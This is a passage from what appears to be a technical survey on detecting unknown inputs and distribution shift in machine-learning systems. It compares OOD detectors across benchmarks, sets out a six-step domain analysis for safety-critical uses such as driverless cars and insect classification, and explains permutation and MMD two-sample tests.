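The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, and Garov and Chaudhuri quantify the failure. If a share α of inputs are unknowns, every procedure has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some worlds without overlap. When one input in ten is an unknown, this minimum is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a system that accepts everything.

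These theorems rule out a guarantee for all possible unknowns, but not good performance on some of them. In the bell-curve example, the simple detector caught 98% of the first group, even though both groups overlap with the normal data because a bell curve never quite reaches zero. The positive results also require information that normal examples can't supply, such as τ. A team would have to get this distance from its knowledge of the domain and know that it holds in the features its detector uses.

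### Rankings that change with the data

Experiments suggest that typical detectors have different blind spots. Most standard detectors use either the classifier's outputs or its internal features. The simplest output score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier assigns to its top label. A common feature score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, accounting for how the features vary together.

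*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared MSP, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on 16 pairs of normal and unknown image sets. No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis detector did better than ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only 3 with a tenth of the training data.

Two small artificial datasets illustrate why no single detector catches every kind of unknown. In one, the unknowns lay far from all normal data and far from the boundary between the two known classes. The classifier was very confident about them, so maximum softmax probability (MSP), which flags low-confidence inputs, had an AUROC of 0, while a distance score had an AUROC of 1. In the other, the unknowns lay close to the boundary and near a few stray normal points. MSP then scored 1 and the distance score 0.325. The classifier labelled every normal test point correctly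 in both cases, so its accuracy could not be used to predict which detector would fail.

Those tests covered only new classes. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced BROAD, a benchmark with five types of unknown. The normal data is ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unknowns are novel classes, adversarial inputs, computer-generated images, corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs that show two known classes at once. The table gives AUROC for several detectors on a vision transformer, a common type of image model. The last row is an ensemble that combines eight scores.

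| Detector | Novel classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM, which combines outputs and features | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

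ViM has an AUROC of 0.96 on novel classes but is close to guessing on attacks, so a team that tested it only on novel classes might wrongly expect it to detect an attack. The all-layer Mahalanobis detector is the best of the four single detectors on corruptions and attacks but scores only 0.26 on images with two classes. Like the detector tested on the narrow bell curve, it rates those unknowns as more normal than the normal images.

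Rankings can also reverse when the type of normal image changes. *SABRE* (2026) compared detectors on natural photographs and on images of tissue. No detector scored below 0.5 on photographs, but the confidence-based detectors did on tissue, including some that had been among the best on photographs. Density-based detectors remained reliable in both settings, but a different detector came first in each.

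*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) found the same problem outside images, in models that work with computer programs. For models that generate code, a detector based on sequence improbability reached an AUROC of 0.99 in an offline test when the programming language changed. When the code came from a different time, the best detector reached only 0.68. For classification, one shift substantially reduced the models' performance while every detector stayed below 0.59. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model is still working well.

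Even a new training method can change how well a detector works. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on the same images by different methods. Average detection improved as the network's accuracy rose to about 76%, the level reached with standard training, and then declined slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further. Some detectors that rely on outputs or on particular patterns of activation declined much more than others. A team that retrains its classifier for better accuracy should therefore test the detector again, even if the unknowns have not changed.

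### Scores that measure something else

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these failures are built into the standard approach. An output score measures how unsure the model is about which known label to choose. A feature score measures how far the model's internal representation of the input is from those it produced in training. Either score may correlate with the probability that the input comes from a different distribution, but neither measures that probability.

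A classifier only has to learn features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.54. Scores based on the classifier's outputs depend on the same features, so they can't recover the missing information either.

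Output scores can also mislead because a model can be unsure about a normal input. Many ImageNet photographs contain more than one labelled object, and the models were much less certain about these than about other normal images. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of novel classes, AUROC was only about 0.6. The models also often made confident mistakes. Across 14 models with ImageNet as the normal data, output scores had an average FPR95 above 60%, so they accepted most unknowns.

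To measure how well the features could distinguish unknowns from normal images, the team trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both. A real detector can't be trained this way because it has no examples of the unknowns. The team treats the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as error that no detector using those features could avoid. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better. Still, real detectors did clearly worse than the oracle, so the features often contained useful information that the detectors did not use.

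Much of this loss came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best revealed a particular set of unknowns raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one experiment, keeping the directions that helped with one set of novel classes made detection worse for textures and for plants and animals. This is the likelihood ratio argument in practice, because the useful directions depend on p_out, which the training data contains no information about.

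One popular remedy is outlier exposure, in which engineers add examples of possible unknowns during training and train the model to give low-confidence predictions on them. When Li and colleagues tried it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most sets of novel classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also made the classifier less robust to covariate shift, lowering accuracy on altered images of the known classes by over 10%. For the drone that flies at night, training for low confidence on unusual images may make it worse at recognising familiar objects in the dark.

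Adding an "unknown" class has a similar limitation. One team trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unknowns. The model recognised bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Developers who can name their likely unknowns could still benefit from this method, as long as they don't rely on it to catch others.

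Some apparent detector failures are faults in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced a detector's AUROC of 0.33 on one benchmark to a class that the model had been trained on but the benchmark counted as unknown. After a correction, the AUROC was 0.91. The paper presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, and also finds a similar gap between ordinary detectors and ones that have seen the unknowns. The mislabeled class is a reason to check that a test's "unknowns" are unknown to the model before rejecting a detector.

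### Level and sharpness

Some newer detectors use models such as CLIP, which learn from huge numbers of captioned images to score how well an image matches a piece of text. Engineers can list their known classes by name, compare each image with phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and flag images that match none of them well. This requires no training on the task, but a detector that works on one set of classes may not work on another.

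De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, using CLIP and seven detectors on 17 sets of normal images. Every detector had an FPR95 (lower is better) above 80% on at least one set. The table gives FPR95 for four of the seven.

| Normal images | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
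| CUB-200, bird species | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| Average of 16 sets | 51% | 56% | 35% | 37% |
| Worst of 16 sets | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |

The Mahalanobis detector has the best average but would be a poor choice for ImageNet. The averages and worst cases exclude one set whose unknowns included some of its own images.

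Many of the 17 tests used a shared pool of unknowns without removing every category that overlapped with the normal classes, so they are stress tests more than clean measurements of novelty detection. But the finding doesn't depend on them, because five of the seven detectors still exceeded 80% at least once on the five sets with stricter tests (two versions of ImageNet, two of CIFAR, and handwritten digits). The exceptions were MaxLogit, at 75%, and GL-MCM, a version of MCM that also looks at parts of the image, at 68%.

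The detectors catch different kinds of unknowns because they use the match scores differently. Let ℓ_c be the match between an image and class c. The level is the highest match, max ℓ_c. The sharpness is the highest match minus the average over all classes, which is large when one class stands out. MaxLogit uses the level. MCM converts the matches into probabilities that sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every match leaves these probabilities unchanged, so MCM ignores the level and in effect measures only sharpness.

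Suppose the known classes are 200 species of bird. A photograph of a sparrow might match "sparrow" at 0.33 and the average species at 0.30, since all birds look somewhat alike. A photograph of a chair might have a best match of 0.18 and an average of 0.15. The sharpness, or gap between the best match and the average, is 0.03 for both photographs, so only the level of the best match separates the sparrow from the chair. This fits the result for CUB-200, where MaxLogit accepted 2% of unknowns and MCM accepted 23%.

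Sharpness is a useful signal on ImageNet because a normal photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 varied classes much better than the rest, while many unknowns match no class distinctly. Satellite images are very different from the photographs and captions that CLIP learned from, so even the normal ones match no class sharply, and MCM is close to useless. The Mahalanobis detector, which here learns the typical features of normal images without using their true labels, separates normal satellite images from unknown ones almost perfectly.

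NegLabel adds outside knowledge by comparing each image with thousands of other words from WordNet, a large English dictionary database, and treating a good match with one of them as a sign of an unknown. This works well for ImageNet, but the words it picks overlap by about 90% from task to task. On CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits, these words worked poorly, and NegLabel did worse than MCM.

The best detector can also depend on the model. In a separate comparison of five detectors, De la Jara and colleagues replaced CLIP with two other models of the same general kind, and the best detector changed on 7 of 13 tasks. They recommend that teams report the worst result as well as the average, and repeat the test whenever the normal data or the model changes.

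### What combinations and larger models recover

Using several detectors together should help if they miss different unknowns. In the bell-curve example, a combined detector could flag both the largest and the smallest values of |x|, splitting the 5% false-alarm rate equally between them. It would catch 96% of the first group, slightly fewer than before, and 5% of the second, up from 1 in 11,000 but no higher than the rate at which it flags normal inputs. Combining scores can catch unknowns that one score misses, but it can't separate unknowns from normal inputs when they look normal on every score.

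The ensemble in BROAD combines scores more flexibly. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, to several detection scores computed on normal images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The ensemble flags an input if its combination of scores is improbable under this mixture, even when each score alone looks ordinary. On the vision transformer, its average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the best single detector. It seldom beat the best single detector on any one type of unknown, but its AUROC never fell as low as the 0.26 in the table.

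The gain was smaller on ResNet-50. The paper's text gives it as 4.04 percentage points, but the gain is only 1.9 points, from 0.72 to 0.74, when compared with SHE, a stronger single detector in the paper's table. The ensembles with the most scores are also slow, taking up to about 14 times as long as running the classifier once. A version with five faster scores adds 19% to 25% to the classifier's running time and was nearly as good on the vision transformer. The attacks in BROAD targeted the classifier and not the detector, so these results don't show how well the ensembles would withstand attacks on the detector. According to the paper, attacks designed to evade a detector usually succeed.

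Simple averaging is riskier because a detector that ranks inputs backwards cancels out a good one. In *SABRE*, equal weighting of the chosen detectors stayed near chance where some of them were inverted in this way. Li and colleagues found that adding the Mahalanobis and MSP scores improved detection of textures for some models but had no consistent benefit on other unknowns.

De la Jara and colleagues designed their combined guard so that a good score can't compensate for a bad one. The guard converts the original detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among normal images and uses the lowest of the three. A chair with normal sharpness but an unusually low level would therefore be rejected. On the five stricter image sets, the guard reduced the average FPR95 of every detector it was applied to by 9.3 to 35.9 percentage points. MCM's average fell from 42.6% to 30.5%,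 and the Mahalanobis detector's fell from 40.0% to 21.7%, the best result. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised MCM's average to 54.1%, so the improvement came from the added information, not just from having more ways to reject an image.

The guard also made the choice of detector less important. Among five detectors that use only the class names, the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3. But on the full ImageNet task, MCM with the guard still accepted 54% of unknowns, down from 60%.

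The team developed the guard on smaller versions of the same five tasks, so results with other models are a fairer test. With MCM, the average FPR95 fell by 14.3 points on one new model and by 8.6 on the other, but results got worse on five of the ten individual tasks. In a wider test with nine models, the largest deterioration on a single task was 16 points. A version that keeps two thirds of the weight on the original score limited the worst deterioration to about 1 point, but its average gain was only about 1.5 points. The researchers chose that weighting after seeing where the first version failed, so the result needs to be confirmed on new data.

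Larger models trained on more varied data are another answer, since they have more features for telling new things from familiar ones. Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps. But on their hardest test, with novel classes close to those of ImageNet, their measure of unavoidable error shrank very slowly as models grew. It was still over 5% for the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, and the best practical detector had a higher error.

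Features that improve detection of one kind of unknown may also do little for another. On the BROAD benchmark, the detector ViM had an AUROC on novel classes of 0.82 with ResNet-50 and 0.96 with the more accurate vision transformer, but on adversarial inputs its AUROC was 0.63 and 0.57 respectively. The two models differ in more than size and accuracy, so this isn't a clean test of scale, but it shows that adversarial inputs can be harder to detect with a more accurate classifier.

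All of these combinations evaluate one input at a time, so even the best would miss the label shift in the clinic's X-rays and the car's flat tyre.

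## Analysing the domain for likely unknowns before choosing a detector

Every detector relies on an assumption about the unknowns it will encounter, so a team needs some idea of the likely unknowns before it can choose a detector well. A domain analysis is a study of which unknowns are likely, how harmful they would be and where they would show up. Doing it first also avoids a bias, because engineers who have already chosen a camera-based detector may think mostly of unknowns that a camera can capture.

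*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) gives similar advice for driverless cars. Systems engineers separate the problem space (what a system needs to be able to do) from the solution space (how to build it), and the paper recommends analysing the problem without assuming any particular technology. The procedure below has six steps. Teams will usually repeat some of them, since a later step can show that the ODD needs to change.

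### Step 1: state the conditions and the task

The team first writes down the ODD and the model's task, including its inputs, its outputs and who or what acts on them. Nolte and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a driverless car on straight city streets with one lane in each direction and parking lanes alongside. The ODD includes pedestrians and parked vehicles of various types. As the car approaches a row of parked vehicles, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. Even this short description leads to requirements, because the model needs labels for the things the car has to deal with.

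The description should cover the system as well as its surroundings. Under the standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a car's speed, computing power and sensing ability are part of the ODD. The team also needs to write down what the system must do. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out that an ODD states where a vehicle may operate but not what it must be able to do there. They list 21 example behaviours, from keeping a safe following distance to docking at a bay.

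No description of an open setting can be complete. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) use a single intersection as an example in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. A planner may need only the lanes, signs and road users, but a camera model is also affected by light, weather, colour and texture, and the combinations are practically infinite at the pixel level. They suggest describing the operational design domain (ODD) in ordinary terms and recording data in many real conditions, so that the data includes details nobody specified.

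### Step 2: list what could change

A fixed set of prompts helps a group think of cases beyond those it already remembers. Most of the examples below come from Hodge and colleagues or ISO 21448.

| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensors | A garage refits the camera at a different angle |
| Surroundings | A closed bridge sends the car through a tunnel |
| Objects | A builder's skip stands in the parking lane |
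| People's behaviour | A driver turns on a motorway function in a city, and the car ignores a stop sign |
| Rules | The car meets a road sign that its specification omits |
| The system's own dynamics | The tyres lose grip |

Published models of the ODD can supply more detailed prompts. Shinde and colleagues use six layers from the German research project PEGASUS: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. They combine the layers with the required behaviours to generate families of test scenarios, such as changing lanes in rain or fog. All six layers describe the world outside the vehicle, so a team that uses them should add prompts for the vehicle's sensors and dynamics.

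Guide words are another source of ideas. They come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method developed in the chemical industry. A group takes each part of a design and asks what would happen if it departed from its intended behaviour in the way each word suggests. For the street with parked cars, the group might produce the following entries.

| Guide word | Possible unknown | Likely kind |
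|---|---|---|
| No | Fresh asphalt has no lane markings | Covariate shift |
| More | A crowd leaving a stadium fills the road | Contextual novelty |
| Less | Wet leaves reduce the tyres' grip | Changed dynamics |
| As well as | A pedestrian is carrying a ladder | Contextual novelty |
| Part of | Only a head shows above a parked car | Covariate shift |
| Reverse | A car drives the wrong way down the lane | Contextual novelty |
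| Other than | Something other than a vehicle occupies a parking space | Novel object, if no label fits |
| Late | The brakes respond later than the controller expects | Changed dynamics |

Many combinations of guide word and design element will be impossible or harmless, and the group can cross those off.

### Step 3: work backward from harms

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a possible harm, rather than from a change that might cause one, as the prompts do. It builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, who treats safety as a control problem. In Dietterich's summary of her view, the controller includes the organisations that build, run and regulate a system, and the disturbances it must handle include budget cuts and staff reductions. A domain analysis for a car might therefore consider what happens if the depot stops cleaning the car's cameras.

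The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, divides STPA into four steps. They could be applied to the street with parked cars as follows.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The team wants to prevent collisions with pedestrians.
2. Model the control structure. The camera model reports objects to a planner, which commands the brakes and steering, and the sensors then report the result. The diagram should also include any remote operators and the people who issue software updates.
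3. Identify unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is wrong for the situation, because it comes at the wrong time, or because it lasts too long or not long enough. Here, the planner tells the car to follow the lane at a speed that leaves too little room to stop.
4. Identify causal scenarios, meaning the reasons why the planner might do this. One is that its picture of the world has no category for hidden areas, so it treats the space between two parked vehicles as empty.

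Nolte and colleagues reach much the same conclusion using the concepts of ISO 21448. The standard defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in the specification or a limit on performance that can contribute to dangerous behaviour, and a triggering condition as the circumstance that activates it. In this case, the insufficiency is that the specification omits hidden areas, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in one of them. They propose including hidden areas in the car's model of the world and labelling them in the training data. An OOD detector would be little help, because a row of parked vehicles on a city street is an ordinary image.

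The analysis should list the triggers as well as the errors they cause. Abrecht and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch use the example of a model that misses a stop sign. The cause could be a pattern that an attacker has placed in the scene, or a design of sign that was absent from the training data. Training on more pictures of unusual signs would fix only the second problem. An error may also do no harm. For example, the car still stops if the model mistakes the new sign for another sign that requires stopping.

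### Step 4: search records and ask other people

Other people may already know about things the design team does not. The bibliography of ISO 21448 includes several collections of accident data, such as Britain's STATS19 and the German In-Depth Accident Study. These can help a team estimate how often particular situations lead to crashes. But records of ordinary traffic mostly concern human drivers, so they are a poor guide to mistakes that only a machine would make. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

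Expert catalogues partly fill this gap. Abrecht and colleagues describe 14 sources of weakness in perception models, grouped under the open world, the data, the neural network and the evaluation. Local knowledge also helps because, as Madala and Do note, some road features occur in only a few places and aren't widely known. A team could ask delivery drivers, mechanics and road crews in the area where the car will operate what has surprised them there.

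### Step 5: record each entry

Each unknown on the list needs the same six pieces of information:

- **Kind.** This is the answer to the sorting questions, such as covariate shift or novel object.
- **Expected rate.** A rough range, per hour or per thousand inputs, is enough to start with.
- **Severity.** The team records the worst plausible harm if the system carries on as normal.
- **Where it would show.** This could be one input, many inputs together, the system's movement, or nowhere in the data from the present sensors.
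- **Time to react.** This is the time between the first detectable sign and the harm.
- **Response.** The team records what the system or its operators would do after an alarm.

The rate and severity of an unknown together show how good a detector has to be. In an example about a truck on a freeway, Dietterich gives 1 in 10⁸ hours as an acceptable risk of death. Suppose such a truck meets lost cargo once in 10,000 hours and that, without a detector, one encounter in 1,000 leads to a death. That is one death in 10⁷ hours, ten times the limit. The detector and the response would together have to prevent at least 90% of these deaths, even if lost cargo were the only danger. If the team allots a tenth of the acceptable risk to lost cargo, the detector and response would have to prevent 99%. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements at the specification stage, and this calculation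 is one way to arrive at them.

The time available to react rules out some detectors. A monitor that needs 500 images takes 50 seconds to raise an alarm at ten images a second. This is fast enough to detect an ageing lens. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, so the same monitor is too slow to detect a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead.

### Step 6: choose a remedy for each entry

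Once the record is complete, the team can choose remedies. A detector is often not the best one.

- **A better sensor.** If an unknown leaves no trace in the present data, no detector that uses that data can find it. Dietterich suggests adding sensors that can see past a new type of obstruction. A pressure gauge would similarly reveal a flat tyre directly.
- **More data.** If the team can name the unknown and collect examples, it can add them to the training set. For a novel object, this usually means adding a class.
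- **A narrower ODD.** If an unknown is dangerous and the system can do its job without facing it, the makers can exclude the conditions in which it occurs. They then need a reliable way to tell when the system is leaving the new ODD.
- **A detector.** This suits unknowns that the team can't remove in these ways but that show up early enough for a response.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate ones that "wrap" around it. A built-in detector is efficient, but its performance depends on the model's. A separate detector can be tailored to a task, but it requires running a second algorithm. They also warn that detection affects the design of the whole system, because an alarm may have to bring in a human or start a safe fallback. If the team can't fill in the response for an entry, a detector for it would raise alarms that nobody can act on.

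### The stream insects

The stream-insect classifier covered 54 taxa in a country with about 1,200 species, and its equal error rate for novel specimens was an estimated 20%. At that rate, in a sample of 1,000 specimens of which 100 were novel, the detector would accept 20 of the novel specimens as known taxa and reject 180 of the 900 known ones. It would flag 260 specimens, of which 80, fewer than a third, would be novel.

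Whether this is tolerable depends on how common novel specimens are. In the example, 20 of the 740 accepted specimens are novel, or about 3%. If half of the sample were novel, the same detector would accept 100 novel specimens and 400 known ones, so 20% of those it accepted would be novel. We can't tell from the species counts which case is more realistic. The 54 taxa are under 5% of the American total if each is a single species, but they may include the most common insects in a given stream.

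A domain analysis would have included measuring this rate before anyone built a detector. An entomologist could identify everything in a few typical samples and count the specimens that fall outside the 54 taxa. If the true rate were 10%, a random sample of 500 specimens would usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points. Insects from one stream tend to be alike, so the specimens should come from many streams.

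The project's record might have looked like the table below, which omits the time to react because the lab would probably have days in every case.

| Entry | Kind | Expected rate | Severity | Where it would show | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species outside the 54 taxa | Novel object | To be measured, 10% in the example | High if it passes for a species that indicates clean or polluted water | One image | Send to an entomologist, and add common species to the training set |
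| Leaves and trash | Novel object | Probably most samples | Low if removed | One image | Remove by hand before photography, or add a "debris" class |
| Taxa in different proportions from the training set | Label shift | Nearly every sample | High if it biases the counts | Counts over a whole sample | Correct the counts, without an alarm |
| A new camera or lamp in the lab | Covariate shift | Every few years | High, since it could affect every count | Many images | Photograph reference specimens again before using it |

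The label shift entry is easy to overlook. The training set had 100 specimens of each taxon, but the biologists wanted to measure how the proportions vary with pollution. An alarm for label shift would therefore go off almost every time, in response to the change they are looking for. Leaves and trash are familiar to anyone who has emptied a net and are easy to collect, so there is no reason to leave them to a general novelty detector.

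The lab's long time to react also affects which detectors are workable. If an entomologist checks all 260 flagged specimens, the lab loses none of the known ones, and the only remaining novelty errors are the 20 novel specimens that the detector accepted. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so it would also mislabel about 72 of the 720 accepted known specimens, assuming that these were no easier to classify than average. At this rate of novelty, better classification might improve the results more than better novelty detection. If the lab instead discards the flagged specimens, it loses 180 known ones, and any taxon that the detector flags unusually often will seem rarer than it is.

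The analysis might also have led the team to narrow the ODD, since a classifier for the streams of one region needs far fewer labels than one for the whole country. The team could also have used broader labels, such as genus or family, wherever these are enough to assess pollution.

### What the road-vehicle standards require

Three documents set out much of this work for road vehicles. The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022, and ISO began work on a draft of the second edition in July 2026. The standard covers harm from functional insufficiencies, including those of machine learning, and from foreseeable misuse. Electronic faults fall under ISO 26262 and deliberate attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, so a complete list of unknowns will include entries outside the scope of ISO 21448.

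Under ISO 21448, a team identifies hazards and sets a criterion for acceptable risk, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. It then looks for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the planning software, sensors and actuators, and changes the design where the risk is too high. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Listing a hazardous scenario makes it known, but it stays hazardous until the team finds a remedy.

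According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard also requires makers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in use for new risks. Test driving alone can't validate this for very rare harms. Showing with 95% confidence that deaths occur less than once in 10⁸ hours would take about 300 million hours of driving without a death. Analysis can direct testing towards the conditions most likely to cause trouble.

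ISO/PAS 8800, first published in December 2024, extends this approach to the AI parts of a vehicle. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. Its draft left hazard and risk analysis to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and related standards. In the published edition, the section on safety requirements, which includes refining the definition of the input space, comes before the section on selecting AI technologies and protective measures. Later sections cover the safety analysis of datasets and data collection from vehicles in use. Nolte and colleagues criticise the document for requiring a traceable link between the safety of the whole vehicle and that of its AI components without giving a method for making one. Their hidden-pedestrian case sketches such a link, but they say it needs further research.

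UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard includes long lists of prompts for developers to consider. UL describes these lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add items relevant to their own operational design domain (ODD). The standard covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but not the details of information security.

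The prompts may also be useful outside road transport. The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) noted that many of them would apply to other kinds of autonomous system, though it was not meant to cover those fully.

### Unknowns that nobody can list

Engineers can't identify every unknown, as Madala and Do accept, so completing a domain analysis doesn't prove that a system is safe. They read the standards as mainly requiring evidence that unknowns are rare and a way to accumulate knowledge of them as they occur.

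However, people already know about much of what is unknown to a model. Entomologists, for example, knew most of the missing insect species. A list can also include broad categories. Nobody could have listed COVID-19 in 2018, but a radiologist could have listed "a lung disease without a label". The response would have been the same, to send the X-ray to a doctor.

The list should end with an entry for everything else, which needs a cautious default response and, where practical, a general detector. Data collected during use can later help estimate how many kinds of unknown remain unseen. A team can reasonably stop adding entries when new ones no longer change the planned sensors, data, detectors or responses.

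### Tailored and general detectors

Another objection is that a list of likely unknowns produces detectors that catch only the unknowns on it. Evidence supports this concern, since training a detector on some examples of unknowns often fails to help it detect others. Dietterich describes a related danger in system design. Engineers who optimise a system for cost and weight while protecting it against known hazards may leave it with little safety margin. A small change in conditions can then cause a new type of failure, even if the system has become safer against the hazards on the list.

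A general detector also misses some kinds of unknowns, so the choice depends on how much of the harm comes from listed unknowns. Suppose that, at the same rate of false alarms, a tailored detector catches 95% of listed unknowns and 20% of the rest, while a general one catches 60% of both. If all unknowns are equally harmful, the tailored detector is better when listed unknowns make up more than about 53% of those the system meets. Operators can check this share once the system is in use by counting how many of the unknowns that caused incidents were already on the list.

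Teams can use both types, but every added detector brings more false alarms. Five detectors that each flag 1% of normal inputs will together flag almost 5% if their false alarms are independent. It therefore makes sense to reserve tailored detectors for the highest-risk entries and use one general detector for the rest. Hodge and colleagues note that a detector that learns a boundary around normal data can find anomalies that nobody anticipated, if the training data is clean and covers normal conditions well.

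The team should also keep some listed unknowns out of the development of its detectors and use them only for testing. If a detector catches the unknowns used to build it but misses the ones held back, it has overfitted to the first group and will probably do badly on unknowns the team didn't list.

### Systems with no fixed domain

Another objection is that a general-purpose model has no ODD to analyse, since anyone can use it for anything. Driving standards already deal with a similar case, as ISO 21448 applies even to level 5 vehicles, which have the highest level of automation and, by definition, an unlimited ODD. Their makers can't exclude difficult conditions, but they can list the behaviours the vehicles need and work backward from harms.

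With most general-purpose models, the analysis is easier for the user than for the supplier. A hospital that uses such a model to sort referral letters knows what the letters look like, who reads the results and what could happen if an urgent case is missed. The company that supplies the model knows much less about this, so the objection applies more strongly to the supplier.

The analysis would still be needed if large models made detectors more accurate. Dietterich expects these models to improve both the detection and the diagnosis of anomalies because they already represent most of the known world. An insect detector built on better features might well beat the 20% error rate from 2011. At a 5% error rate, it would accept 5 of the 100 novel specimens and reject 45 of the 900 known ones. But the lab would still have to find out how common novel specimens are in its streams, which species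 matter for judging pollution and who will examine the flagged specimens.

Better features also can't reveal what the sensors don't record, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Large models may be more useful for drafting the list, by suggesting objects and situations that the team has overlooked. Their knowledge may be unreliable, so people who know the domain should check each suggestion, especially any estimate of how often something occurs.

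## Detecting distribution shift

Some shifts, such as the drop in the clinic's share of ill patients, can be detected only across many inputs. A monitor for distribution shift therefore compares a window of recent inputs with a reference group from the conditions in which the team validated the model.

The result applies to the window as a whole. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a widely used comparison of such monitors, notes that its method can't be used to decide whether a particular input is out-of-distribution.

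### A two-sample test, step by step

A two-sample test checks whether two groups of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) describes the usual procedure. Systems that monitor images add a step at the start.

1. **Summarise each input.** An image has too many pixels to compare directly, so the monitor reduces it to a short list of numbers, such as the classifier's output probabilities or its internal features.
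2. **Choose a false-alarm rate.** This is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, often 5%.
3. **Compute a statistic.** This single number measures how far apart the two groups are.
4. **Find the p-value.** This is the chance of a statistic at least as large if nothing has changed. The monitor raises an alarm if it is below the chosen rate.

A permutation test finds the p-value by shuffling the data between the two groups. Suppose four reference images have brightness 10, 11, 12 and 13, and four recent ones have 14, 15, 16 and 17. The averages differ by 4. There are 70 ways to split these eight numbers into two groups of four, and only two of them, the real split and its mirror image, give a difference that large. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm. With larger groups, the software checks only a random sample of the splits.

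A difference in averages would miss a change in spread, such as the narrow bell curve inside the wide one. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect both. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, which Rabanser and colleagues define as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ). This equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference group) + (average similarity within the recent group) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups).

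If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.6 between the groups, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. If nothing has changed, inputs resemble the other group as much as their own, so MMD² is close to zero. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), the test will detect any change that affects the kernel averages, given enough data.

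*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that a permutation test keeps to its set false-alarm rate at any sample size, as long as the inputs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Consecutive video frames break this condition because they are nearly copies of one another. A team can partly solve the problem by shuffling whole trips instead of single frames. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) similarly kept the four images from each breast-scan exam together.

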